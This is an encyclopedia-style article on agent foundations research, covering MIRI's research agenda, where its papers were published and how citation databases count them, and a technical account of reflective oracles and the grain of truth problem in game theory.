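# Peer-reviewed publications and citations of agent foundations research

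## What agent foundations research is, and how publications and citations are counted

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents, which are models of a reasoner that holds beliefs, has goals and chooses actions. Researchers hope their results will help make advanced artificial intelligence safe. They draw on logic, probability theory, game theory and the philosophy of rational choice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until 2013, produced most of the early papers.

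Many of those papers first appeared on MIRI's own website or on a preprint server, and only some later passed peer review. Publication and citation records can indicate how far the work has reached scholars elsewhere.

### The research programme

Agent foundations research predates its name. In December 2014, MIRI's post *Our new technical research agenda overview* introduced a document by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". In July 2016 MIRI retitled it "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests" to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, and "agent foundations" became the label for the whole line of work.

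In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that testing alone cannot establish the safety of a system more capable than its makers, because such a system may act in ways that no test covered. They used chess to illustrate what was missing. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers could use the idea to understand what their practical shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent machine.

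Five problems make up most of the agenda. The problem of realistic world-models is how an agent should learn about a world that contains it, since the standard mathematical models place the learner outside whatever it learns about. Decision theory concerns what makes one action the best available to a deterministic program, which has to weigh what would happen if it took actions that it will not take. Logical uncertainty is the condition of a reasoner that knows exactly how a machine works but lacks the time to deduce what the machine will do, and the aim is to find a sound way for such a reasoner to assign probabilities. Reflective reasoning, which Soares and Fallenstein call Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge, concerns how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself, when Gödel's second incompleteness theorem stops it from proving that even a system like its own is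 free of contradiction. Corrigibility is the property of an agent that lets its makers correct it or switch it off and has no motive to prevent or cause its own shutdown.

A sixth topic, value learning, is about how a machine could infer from examples what its operators want.

Soares and Fallenstein chose these topics partly because they were "uncrowded", meaning that few researchers worked on them and ordinary AI research looked unlikely to solve them. They did not discuss how this would affect citations, but a subject chosen for its lack of researchers starts out with few people who might cite it.

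MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 to continue independently, because Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic that such research would yield significant results in time. Other researchers also continue the work. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a meeting of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in its series. Some newer researchers use the term more broadly. Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott, in *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, apply it to any conceptual or formal work on agency and alignment, as distinct from "old-school MIRI-type" research informed by logic and decision theory. The older, narrower sense fits the papers that have been in print long enough to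 gather citations. MacDermott also asked whether the field should keep its "idiosyncratic current form" or become more like an ordinary academic field. The most visible difference between the two is where people publish.

### Peer review and the types of outlet

In peer review, a journal editor or conference programme committee sends a manuscript to a few researchers who know the subject before deciding whether to publish it. These referees check the argument, note their objections and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, usually without revealing their names to the authors. Acceptance means that a few competent people found no fatal error and thought the paper worth publishing. Referees sometimes miss mistakes, and their approval is weak evidence that a result matters.

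Outlets differ in how thoroughly they review papers. Journals are the most thorough, and their referees can send a paper back for several rounds of rewriting, which may take years. A conference with refereed proceedings (the published volume of its papers) works to a fixed deadline, normally with one round of review before papers are accepted or rejected. Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference, and their organisers usually review papers lightly. Review of chapters in edited volumes varies, because editors often invite the contributors and then decide for themselves how much revision to ask for. A preprint is a paper posted publicly without peer review, usually on arXiv, the main server for mathematics, physics and computer science. Technical reports have the endorsement of the institution that issues them but no outside review. Blog and forum posts receive only readers' comments.

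Papers in refereed journals and refereed proceedings count as archival. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for research on aligning AI with human values, defines an archival paper as a permanent, citable version of record that authors may not publish again in another journal or conference. Its editors will still consider a much-extended version of a workshop or conference paper, but restoring proofs omitted from the conference version is not enough.

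One piece of work can therefore appear in several outlets, as agent foundations papers often have. Six supporting papers accompanied the 2014 agenda. According to MIRI's publication list, three of them remained technical reports. The paper on corrigibility was presented at a workshop at the 2015 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The paper on decision theory appeared in the proceedings of a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence, shortened and under another title. The paper on value learning began as a technical report, was presented at a workshop in 2016 and became a book chapter in 2018. MIRI's list uses "Paper presented at" for both selective conferences and workshops, so readers have to check which kind of venue an entry refers to.

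In most of the sciences and humanities, journals are the most prestigious place to publish, but in computer science conferences are. The Alignment Journal's founders chose to start a journal, but they list several advantages of conferences. Papers arrive in batches, so submitting authors can review one another, yearly deadlines hurry authors and referees, and everyone meets in person. Speed matters in a field where a result can be out of date within a year, and the best conferences are also selective, rejecting most submissions. Philosophers use conferences mainly to try out drafts. Their organisers seldom publish proceedings, and appointment committees look for articles in journals whose referees have made an author answer objections at length. A philosopher may therefore mistake a paper at a leading AI conference for a talk, and a computer scientist may not see why anyone would wait three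 years to publish in a journal.

Agent foundations fits none of these customs well. The founders of the Alignment Journal complain that traditional journals "often lack familiarity with the alignment literature" and that machine-learning conferences often do not support work outside conventional computer science. They have an interest in saying so because they are promoting a competitor, but the complaint fits a programme that proves theorems in logic for reasons that come from AI. The journal lists "agent foundations" in its scope. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October 2026 that it was open for submissions, too recently to have affected the record.

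### What the citation databases count

Several organisations count citations, and there is no central register. Each builds an index of the scholarly literature, matches the entries in each paper's reference list to the papers they cite, and adds up the matches. One organisation's total for a paper can be several times another's.

An invented example illustrates the reasons. Two researchers, Novak and Lind, post a theorem about self-trusting programs on arXiv in 2016 and publish it in a journal in 2019. Nine works cite it: four journal articles (one in philosophy), two arXiv preprints, a doctoral thesis, a technical report on an institute's website, and a blog post. Two of the journal articles cite the journal version, while the other two and both preprints cite the arXiv version.

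| Database | What enters the count | Plausible total for Novak and Lind |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Anything its crawler finds online that looks like an academic text, including theses and reports | 8 |
| Semantic Scholar | Papers whose text or reference list the Allen Institute for AI, which runs it, can obtain and parse, including preprints | 6 |
| OpenAlex | Crossref's records plus repositories such as arXiv | 6, or 4 and 2 on separate records |
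| Crossref | Reference lists that publishers deposit, where both works have identifiers that Crossref registered | 2 |
| PhilPapers | Works in its own index of philosophy | 1 |

Crossref is a registry where publishers record their articles under permanent codes called DOIs. Its total is low because arXiv gets its DOIs from a different agency, so Crossref doesn't count references to the preprint. OpenAlex, a free index that a nonprofit opened in 2022, may hold the preprint and the article as one record or two. If they are separate records, anyone who looks up only the article sees two citations. PhilPapers is a bibliography that philosophers maintain for their field. It is useful for finding citations by philosophers but of little help in finding others.

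Studies of real papers have found similar gaps. *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018) explains that Google Scholar finds more citations because it crawls the web for documents with an academic structure, while Web of Science and Scopus, the two established subscription databases, select which journals to admit. The largest comparison, *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI* (2020), covered about 3.07 million citations to 2,515 highly cited English-language documents from 2006. Google Scholar found 88% of the citations. Microsoft Academic, whose data OpenAlex inherited when Microsoft closed the service, found 60%, and COCI, an index built from Crossref's open reference lists, found 28%. Publishers have opened many more reference lists since then, so Crossref should do better today. But citations to well-known papers from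 2006 are easier to find than citations to agent foundations papers. Many agent foundations papers exist only as preprints or workshop papers, as do many of the papers that cite them, and selective databases cover this kind of work worst.

The choice of database matters less for ranking papers against each other. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) reports correlations close to 1.0 between Google Scholar's counts and those of the two subscription databases in nearly all of 252 subject categories, with literature the exception at 0.78. But a correlation over thousands of papers is little help in comparing two papers with about a dozen citations each, because one thesis or one missed preprint can reverse their order.

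Google Scholar also makes errors that raise its totals. *A new methodology for comparing Google Scholar and Scopus* (2015) treats "double counts" as a separate problem. If one of the two preprints that cite Novak and Lind later appears in a journal, and the software fails to merge the versions, their count rises from 8 to 9. Checking is laborious because Google provides no bulk download. For *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a 2020 catalogue of research on the safety of "transformative" AI, Riedel and Deibel collected Google Scholar counts with a software plug-in, and corrected by hand a couple of cases in which it had mistaken one paper for another. Forum posts, they noted, collect no citations on Google Scholar, which leaves out a good part of what agent foundations researchers write. OpenAlex has narrower coverage than Google Scholar, but anyone may copy and recheck its data. *Reference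 Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) records that Sorbonne University dropped Web of Science in favour of OpenAlex in December 2023.

A citation count is the number of works that a named database records, as of a stated date, as citing a paper, and it means very little if the database and date aren't given.

### Who cites, and what the citation does

Citation totals also combine three kinds of citation. In a self-citation, the citing and cited works share an author. If the doctoral thesis in the invented case is Lind's, its reference to the theorem is a self-citation. An in-field citation shares no author with the cited paper but comes from someone employed or funded by an organisation devoted to AI risk. The technical report's citation would be in-field if its author worked for an AI safety nonprofit and had never written with Novak or Lind on the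 theorem. All other citations are outside citations, such as one by a university logician who has no funding from the field and generalises the theorem in a logic journal.

Self-citations are easy to spot because both papers list their authors' names. Deciding whether other citations come from inside or outside the field takes judgement. Riedel and Deibel had to make a similar judgement when they assigned papers to organisations. They looked for an organisation in the authors' affiliations or the funding acknowledgements, but made exceptions when an organisation told them that its support had been substantial but not mentioned in the paper, or mentioned but trivial. One funder on their list, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, does not ask researchers to acknowledge it, so some of its support is not recorded in the papers.

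Who counts as an outsider depends on how safety organisations are defined. Riedel and Deibel list seventeen "safety organizations" with an explicit focus on safety "at least in part". These include MIRI, several university centres, and two companies that build AI systems, OpenAI and DeepMind. If the list included only organisations devoted to AI risk, most employees of those two companies would count as outsiders.

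People also hold several posts at once or change jobs. The Alignment Journal's boards include Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematics professor at Toronto who also works on OpenAI's safety team, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate who now directs AI research at another organisation. Garrabrant and his colleagues became independent researchers in 2024. Under a literal reading of the definition, their later citations of other people's MIRI papers count as outside citations if no AI-risk funder supports the researchers, though hardly anyone would call them outsiders to the subject. The most defensible practice is to go by the affiliation and funding printed in the citing paper, and to name the doubtful cases instead of just including them in a total.

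A citation's function is separate from the identity of the citer. A citation can mention the earlier work as background, use or extend its result, or dispute it. Suppose the logician writes in her introduction that several authors have studied programs that reason about themselves, and lists Novak and Lind among five names in brackets. That is a background mention. If her third section then drops one of their assumptions and proves the theorem again, she has extended their result, and her paper as a whole is classified as use. Semantic Scholar automatically sorts citations into background, methods and results. It has no label for disagreement, so finding a dispute requires reading the sentence in the citing paper.

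## Where the papers appeared: a count by venue, 2013 to 2026

The natural place to start a count is MIRI's public list of publications, which in June 2026 covered work from 2001 to 2025. MIRI usually lists an item under the year it first appeared in any form, then adds the journal or conference if there was one. An article from a 2020 issue of a philosophy journal is therefore listed under 2017, alongside a paper that is still a preprint.

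### What counts as an agent foundations paper

The list also includes work on forecasting and ethics, a case study of Leó Szilárd and nuclear weapons, and an article on embryo selection. MIRI does not mark which entries belong to which programme, so any count needs a rule for what to include. This count includes an item if its main subject is how an idealised agent should choose, how it should reason under logical uncertainty, how it can reason about itself or its successors, how it can model a world that contains it, or how its makers can keep it correctable and limited in its aims. Each item counts once, under the most thoroughly reviewed version that MIRI records. The rule excludes papers on trained machine-learning systems, such as "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2019).

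Six items are borderline. Five concern how a machine could learn what people value, a topic that was part of the 2014 agenda but that machine-learning researchers also study for their own reasons. The sixth is a preprint on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once someone starts optimising for it. Excluding these six, 52 items released since 2013 qualify.

| Year on MIRI's list | Journal article | Conference paper | Workshop paper | Book chapter | Preprint | Report, draft or note | Total |
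|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 2014 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2015 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 2016 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 2017 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2018 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2020–2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2022–2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
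| All years | 3 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 24 | 52 |

Twelve of the 52 items (23%) are archival papers. Another 24 are technical reports, working papers, drafts or brief notes that MIRI issued itself. Someone else applying the same rule might classify a few of the unrefereed items differently, such as Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 workshop paper on reinforcement learning, but would probably count the same twelve archival papers.

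Two of the borderline items would raise the count of archival papers from twelve to fourteen. Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" appeared at the 2018 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. It has the better claim to inclusion because it is about corrigibility, studied in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where a machine works out a person's preferences while helping that person. "Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents", by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, appeared at NeurIPS 2018. With all six borderline items included, 14 of 58 items (24%) are archival papers, about the same proportion as without them. The additions would matter more for the list's prestige, because none of the twelve appeared at NeurIPS, which is among the largest and most selective machine learning conferences.

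### The twelve refereed papers

Four of the nine conference papers appeared at the annual Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, whose participants want to build or understand machines with human-level abilities. "Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" was published there in 2014. Two followed in 2015: "Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI", on idealised learners that can be part of the world they learn about, and the shortened decision theory paper. "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" came out in 2016. People at this conference were already interested in the subject, so acceptance there is weaker evidence that the work appealed to other specialists than acceptance elsewhere would be.

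The other five appeared at conferences with their own established subjects. "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", about a proof-checking program that reasons about its own logic, appeared at the 2015 conference on Interactive Theorem Proving. It is the least obvious member of the twelve, but it stems from the same problem of self-reference. An abridged paper on reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device, appeared in the 2015 proceedings of LORI, a conference on logic, rationality and interaction. "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" and "Safely Interruptible Agents" were published at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. "A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience", a short paper on logical induction, appeared at the 2017 conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality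 and Knowledge.

The journal articles took longer to be published. Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, was a preprint in 2016 and appeared in the Journal of Symbolic Logic in 2019. "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Nate Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, went online in 2017 and appeared in The Journal of Philosophy in 2020.

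MIRI still lists the third article, Kosoy and Appel's *Optimal Polynomial-time Estimators* (2020), as "Forthcoming in Journal of Applied Logics", but according to dblp, a computer science bibliography, it appeared on pages 561 to 675 of the journal's seventh volume. Complexity theorists already had "approximation algorithms", which find nearly optimal answers to optimisation problems. Kosoy and Appel extended the idea to questions with a definite answer, for which a reasoner who lacks the time to compute the answer should give a probability instead. MIRI introduced the work in *New paper* (2016) as "a new framework for reasoning under logical uncertainty", which is enough to place it within the programme even though its title doesn't mention agents.

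Eight of the twelve papers were published between 2015 and 2017. Ten were first released in those years, including the articles published in 2019 and 2020. The exceptions are the 2014 conference paper and the decision theory paper, which MIRI issued as a technical report in 2014 before a shortened version was published in 2015. MIRI's list includes no refereed journal or conference version of any paper that qualifies under the strict rule and was first released after 2017.

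One reason is that MIRI decided in 2018 to keep its research private by default, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. But where researchers chose to send their work must also have mattered, because three of the five items from 2017 were already preprints with no refereed version on the list. "Embedded Agency" (2019) and two 2021 papers on new mathematical models of agents and causes were also preprints.

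The list has no entries for 2022 or 2023. It has three for 2024 and four for 2025, all on governance or the evaluation of AI systems. Their topics include how to verify international agreements on AI development, what safety evaluations can and cannot establish, and what governments would need to halt dangerous work. MIRI set up a technical governance team in 2024, the same year its Agent Foundations team left.

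### Refereed work from outside MIRI

After 2021, refereed papers appeared in other venues, and the most substantial group is by Kosoy and Alexander Appel. These papers develop infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to learn and act when none of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts with hypotheses that each assign a definite probability to everything that might happen. Its standard guarantees depend on one of these hypotheses being true, an assumption called realizability. An agent inside a world larger and more complicated than itself can hardly meet this assumption. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis may instead be a set of probability distributions. The agent leaves open which distribution in the set applies on any given occasion and tries to do well in the worst case.

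Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, worked this out for the simplest kind of repeated choice. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent picks one of several options ("arms") in every round and sees what follows. The two main versions are stochastic, where each arm has a fixed probability distribution over rewards, and adversarial, where the rewards can be anything. Useful guarantees in the adversarial version require a limited number of arms or a reward that varies regularly from one arm to the next.

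One of Kosoy's examples falls between the stochastic and adversarial theories. A city sets the duration of its traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a constant average number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined, but the split between the two depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights. The distribution of traffic for a given setting of the lights is not fixed, so the stochastic theory does not apply. There are infinitely many settings, and drivers might change their habits abruptly when a light passes some threshold, so the adversarial theory does not apply either.

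Kosoy attaches to each arm x a credal set H(x), a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. The guaranteed value of the arm is the smallest expected reward that any distribution in the set allows:

value(x) = min over ζ in H(x) of the expected reward when the outcome follows ζ.

The best arm is the one with the highest guaranteed value. Regret over N rounds is N times that value, minus the agent's expected earnings when nature picks the least favourable distributions the sets permit. Kosoy gives an algorithm whose regret in the traffic example grows no faster than the square root of N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Kosoy acknowledges that, because the comparison is with the best worst-case result, an agent that meets this standard may still miss gains available when nature picks more favourable distributions.

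The Journal of Machine Learning Research received the article in November 2024 and published it in July 2025, after one recorded revision. The older preprints took three or four years to appear in journals, although those gaps include any time before submission. The article lists Kosoy's affiliations as the mathematics faculty of the Technion in Haifa and the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, an Israeli organisation.

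*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) generalised the approach and appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory, a leading venue for the mathematics of machine learning. It extends a framework by Dylan Foster and colleagues, which covers both bandits and reinforcement learning, by letting each model assign a convex set of distributions to each decision. The paper's upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, but they are close enough to determine which problems an agent can learn with regret that grows as a power of N with an exponent below 1. In two special cases the results improve on the best earlier bounds, though Appel and Kosoy did not try to make the computation efficient.

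Neither paper has "infra-Bayesian" in its title or abstract. A forum announcement of the conference paper, *New Paper Infra Bayesian Decision Estimation Theory*, uses the term before giving the official title. Kosoy's article opens with the examples of traffic lights and a doctor adjusting a patient's drugs. A referee could judge both papers as contributions to bandit theory without an opinion on AI risk, which may have made them easier to publish. This framing also makes them hard to find by searching for the field's name.

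The bibliography under *Vanessa Kosoy*, on a site that compiles computer scientists' publications, has eight entries from 2019 to 2026. One duplicates the bandit article as a preprint, which leaves seven separate works. Three are refereed, including the 2020 article with Appel, and the other four are preprints.

Two other lines of work remain preprints. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) addresses a difficulty with causal graphs, the diagrams of variables and arrows that statisticians use to represent cause and effect. Every independence that can be read off a good graph should hold in the data (the Markov condition), and the data should contain no others (faithfulness). When one variable is an exact function of others, as the position of an object in a picture is a function of the pixels, generally no graph satisfies both conditions. Garrabrant and colleagues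 replace the graph with a space built from separate factors, and define when two variables are structurally independent within it. They prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that respects the factors, which extends a classical result about graphs.

*Factored space models* continues the work on causes that MIRI released in 2021 and has MIRI among its affiliations, but it is missing from MIRI's list. The IT University of Copenhagen's research register records it as a working paper and preprint, so the omission matters little for the count of refereed papers, though it shows that the list had become incomplete by 2024.

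The other line is by John Wentworth and David Lorell. Latent variables are quantities that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, such as the temperature of a gas when the model observes the motion of its particles. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents who make identical predictions about the same environment but may explain them with different latent variables. It gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its own variables are functions of the other's, so that a translation between them exists. It also proves that no more general conditions would suffice without further assumptions, and shows that the guarantee still holds when there are small errors.

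Wentworth and Lorell first wrote *Natural Latents* for the proceedings of ILIAD, a conference within the field, and a version dated 17 March 2025 survives. In the post that accompanied their rewrite, they called this first attempt "mediocre", chiefly because it relied on variables that the data determine only up to some randomness. The rewrite, also titled *Natural Latents*, uses variables that the data determine exactly, which gives a cleaner theorem. They posted it to arXiv in September 2025, and so far no journal or conference outside the field has published it.

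MIRI kept a list of its own papers, but no institution keeps one for this dispersed work, so there are surely other papers. In these three lines of work, the results that passed outside review are the ones that fitted most easily into an existing technical literature.

### How the numbers compare with the wider field

A July 2026 classification gives some idea of how rare the subject is at the main machine-learning conferences. It covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 through ICML 2026. Its compilers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, and the compilers then sorted those into seventeen subdomains.

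Agent foundations had 27 papers, just over 1% of the safety papers and about one in every 2,000 accepted papers of any kind. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, had 657. Safety research as a whole grew from nine accepted papers in 2019 to 999 in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Much of the growth came from people with no connection to the organisations and funders that the compilers tracked. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a connection, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the compilers could retrieve.

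None of MIRI's twelve papers is among the 27, because none appeared at these conferences. The borderline paper at NeurIPS 2018 came out a year before the classification begins. Kosoy's two recent papers are also excluded, because one went to a learning theory conference and the other to a journal. Even at ICML they might have been classified as general capabilities, since neither abstract mentions safety. The compilers describe the boundary between safety and its neighbours as fuzzy, and note that their data omit workshops, preprints and rejected work. These omissions exclude much of agent foundations, so the count of 27 is best read as a measure of the subject's presence at three conferences.

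In 2020, Riedel and Deibel drew the boundary differently. Their database included a paper if concern about the safety of transformative AI had motivated it, whether or not the text mentioned that concern. They did not want to penalise authors who left the subject out for the sake of appearances, and they admitted that judging motives is subjective. Their rule would include Kosoy's traffic lights paper but exclude any paper that someone would have written without that concern.

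Riedel and Deibel sought near-complete coverage of about 360 formal papers and reports that safety organisations produced between 2016 and 2020, and added some 570 other items less systematically. They gave agent foundations as one example of "technical safety" but did not count it separately, so their database has no earlier figure to compare with the 27. They dated published articles by publication rather than first release, so "Cheating Death in Damascus" is counted under 2020. Apart from some blog posts, the only MIRI work in their 2020 data was papers that had first appeared as preprints several years earlier. They also found that the number of technical papers from safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and could not explain why. The database is a snapshot from December 2020, so it does not cover later years.

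Neither dataset provides a benchmark for citations, but the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, publishes averages. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, reports an average of 28 citations per AI safety article and 16 per AI article. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, reports 33 and 16. The drop from 33 to 28 may come partly from the surge of articles in 2023, which had had little time to gather citations.

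That is the wrong standard for agent foundations papers. ETO trained a machine-learning model to find anything "in the ballpark" of AI safety and security, and it found about 45,000 articles, nearly twenty times as many as the July 2026 classification found at its three conferences over a longer period. The prominent clusters in the earlier edition included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. Thousands of researchers work on those topics, whereas few people worked on the problems in the 2014 agenda. The ETO figures are also means, which a few very heavily cited papers can pull well above what a typical paper receives.

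## Two papers at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence

The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), held in New York in June 2016, included two papers from MIRI's list. Because they share a year and venue, they allow a closer comparison than an average over thousands of unrelated articles. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) is about players in a game who have to predict one another. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) is about how people can interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

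MIRI announced both papers in June 2016. Both use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Because both passed the same conference's review, the venue's prestige cannot explain any difference in how later readers treated them.

### Reflective oracles

The grain of truth paper builds on an idea from 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers no program could find alone. A halting oracle, for instance, can determine whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. But it cannot in general predict a program that also consults a halting oracle, and in a game each player has to predict an opponent that has the same oracle.

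*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrated the difficulty with the game of matching pennies. Ana and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ana wins a dollar if the choices match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose both players are computer programs with unlimited time, and each has the other's source code. If Ben can work out that Ana will play heads, he will play tails. But Ana can work that out too, so she will play tails instead, and no pair of choices is consistent. Neither player can find the other's choice by running its program, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

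Game theorists avoid the problem by letting players choose probabilities. Matching pennies has one Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing alone), and in it both players choose heads half the time. But this approach requires the theorist to list the players separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues objected that a real player is a physical thing like any other. They wanted an agent that could treat its opponents as an ordinary part of its surroundings.

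Their device, the reflective oracle, takes a program and a number p between 0 and 1, and answers 1 or 0. The program may consult the same oracle. The answers follow three rules:

- If the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the program outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

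Random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 would also be wrong, because the program would then always output 1. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. Leike and colleagues note that every reflective oracle must answer 1 to this query with probability one half.

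The same reasoning settles matching pennies. Score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let x and y be the probabilities that Ana and Ben choose heads. Each player has a helper program that outputs 1 with probability

(expected score from heads − expected score from tails + 1) / 2.

The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, then plays heads if the answer is 1 and tails if it is 0. Ana's expected payoff is y from heads and 1 − y from tails, so her helper's probability is y. Ben wins when the choices differ, so his helper's probability is 1 − x.

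If y is above one half, the oracle must answer 1 to Ana, so she always plays heads and x is 1. Ben's helper then has probability 0, so the oracle must answer 0 to him and he always plays tails. That makes y equal to 0, a contradiction. If y is below one half, Ana always plays tails, Ben's helper has probability 1, and y would have to be 1, which is also a contradiction. So y is one half, and a similar argument shows that x is too. The players reach this equilibrium because the oracle's answers are random at the threshold, without either player deciding to randomise.

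Fallenstein and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Players who choose in this way are at a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle obeys its rules on the queries they make, and for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. For any n queries whose programs consult the oracle only about one another, and at most B times each, they also constructed a game with n(2B + 1) players. Any equilibrium of this game supplies valid oracle answers for those queries.

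An oracle that obeys the rules for every program at once is harder to obtain, and they used a fixed-point argument to prove that one exists. Imagine an infinite table with two parts. One part lists, for every query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The other lists, for every program, the probability that the program outputs 1. Any such table, right or wrong, has a set of permitted corrections:

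- **Program entries.** A program that halts with output 1 gets the entry 1, and one that halts with output 0 gets 0. If the program's next step is a coin toss, its new entry is the weighted average of the entries for the two ways it could continue. If its next step is to consult the oracle, the weights are the oracle's listed odds.
- **Oracle entries.** The new entry is 1 if the program's listed probability is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and any number from 0 to 1 if it is equal.

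A table describes a reflective oracle if it is one of its own permitted corrections. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists under certain conditions, one of which is that any average of two permitted corrections is also permitted. This is why the oracle must be able to answer at random. Both 0 and 1 are acceptable at the threshold, so every value between them must be too. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, which makes the close match between oracles and equilibria less surprising.

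The work appeared as a MIRI technical report, as a longer preprint in August 2015, and as a five-page abridgement in the proceedings of LORI, which met in Taipei that October. The proof that a reflective oracle exists is in an appendix to the preprint. Leike and colleagues cited that appendix for the theorem, not the LORI paper, so their refereed paper relies on an unrefereed proof.

### The grain of truth problem

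In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player chooses the best response to their own beliefs and those beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This positive probability is called the "grain of truth".

The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because each player needs a set of strategies that the opponents might be using, and the opponents are reasoning in the same way. The best response to beliefs over the set must therefore belong to the set. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, one small set that works contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on", along with the version that never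 defects first. Adding tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, makes the set fail, because the best response may then lie outside it.

An agent that predicts its surroundings perfectly usually has to be more powerful than they are, and two players cannot each be more powerful than the other. John Nachbar, Dean Foster and Peyton Young had proved that a set with a grain of truth cannot have certain attractive properties all at once.

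Leike and colleagues solved the problem with a reflective oracle. From one player's point of view, the rules of the game and the opponents together form an environment. Leike and colleagues defined a set containing every environment that a program can generate using one fixed reflective oracle. This set includes every environment that a program can generate without the oracle.

A player's beliefs are a weighted mixture of all the environments in the set. A program with the oracle can compute that mixture, so the mixture is itself in the set. A program with the oracle can also carry out the best policy in any of these environments. When there are two actions, the player uses the same helper program as in matching pennies, with the long-run values of the actions in place of the scores, and asks the oracle which action is better. A program with the oracle can therefore play the best response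 to a player's beliefs, so the set already includes opponents who play such responses.

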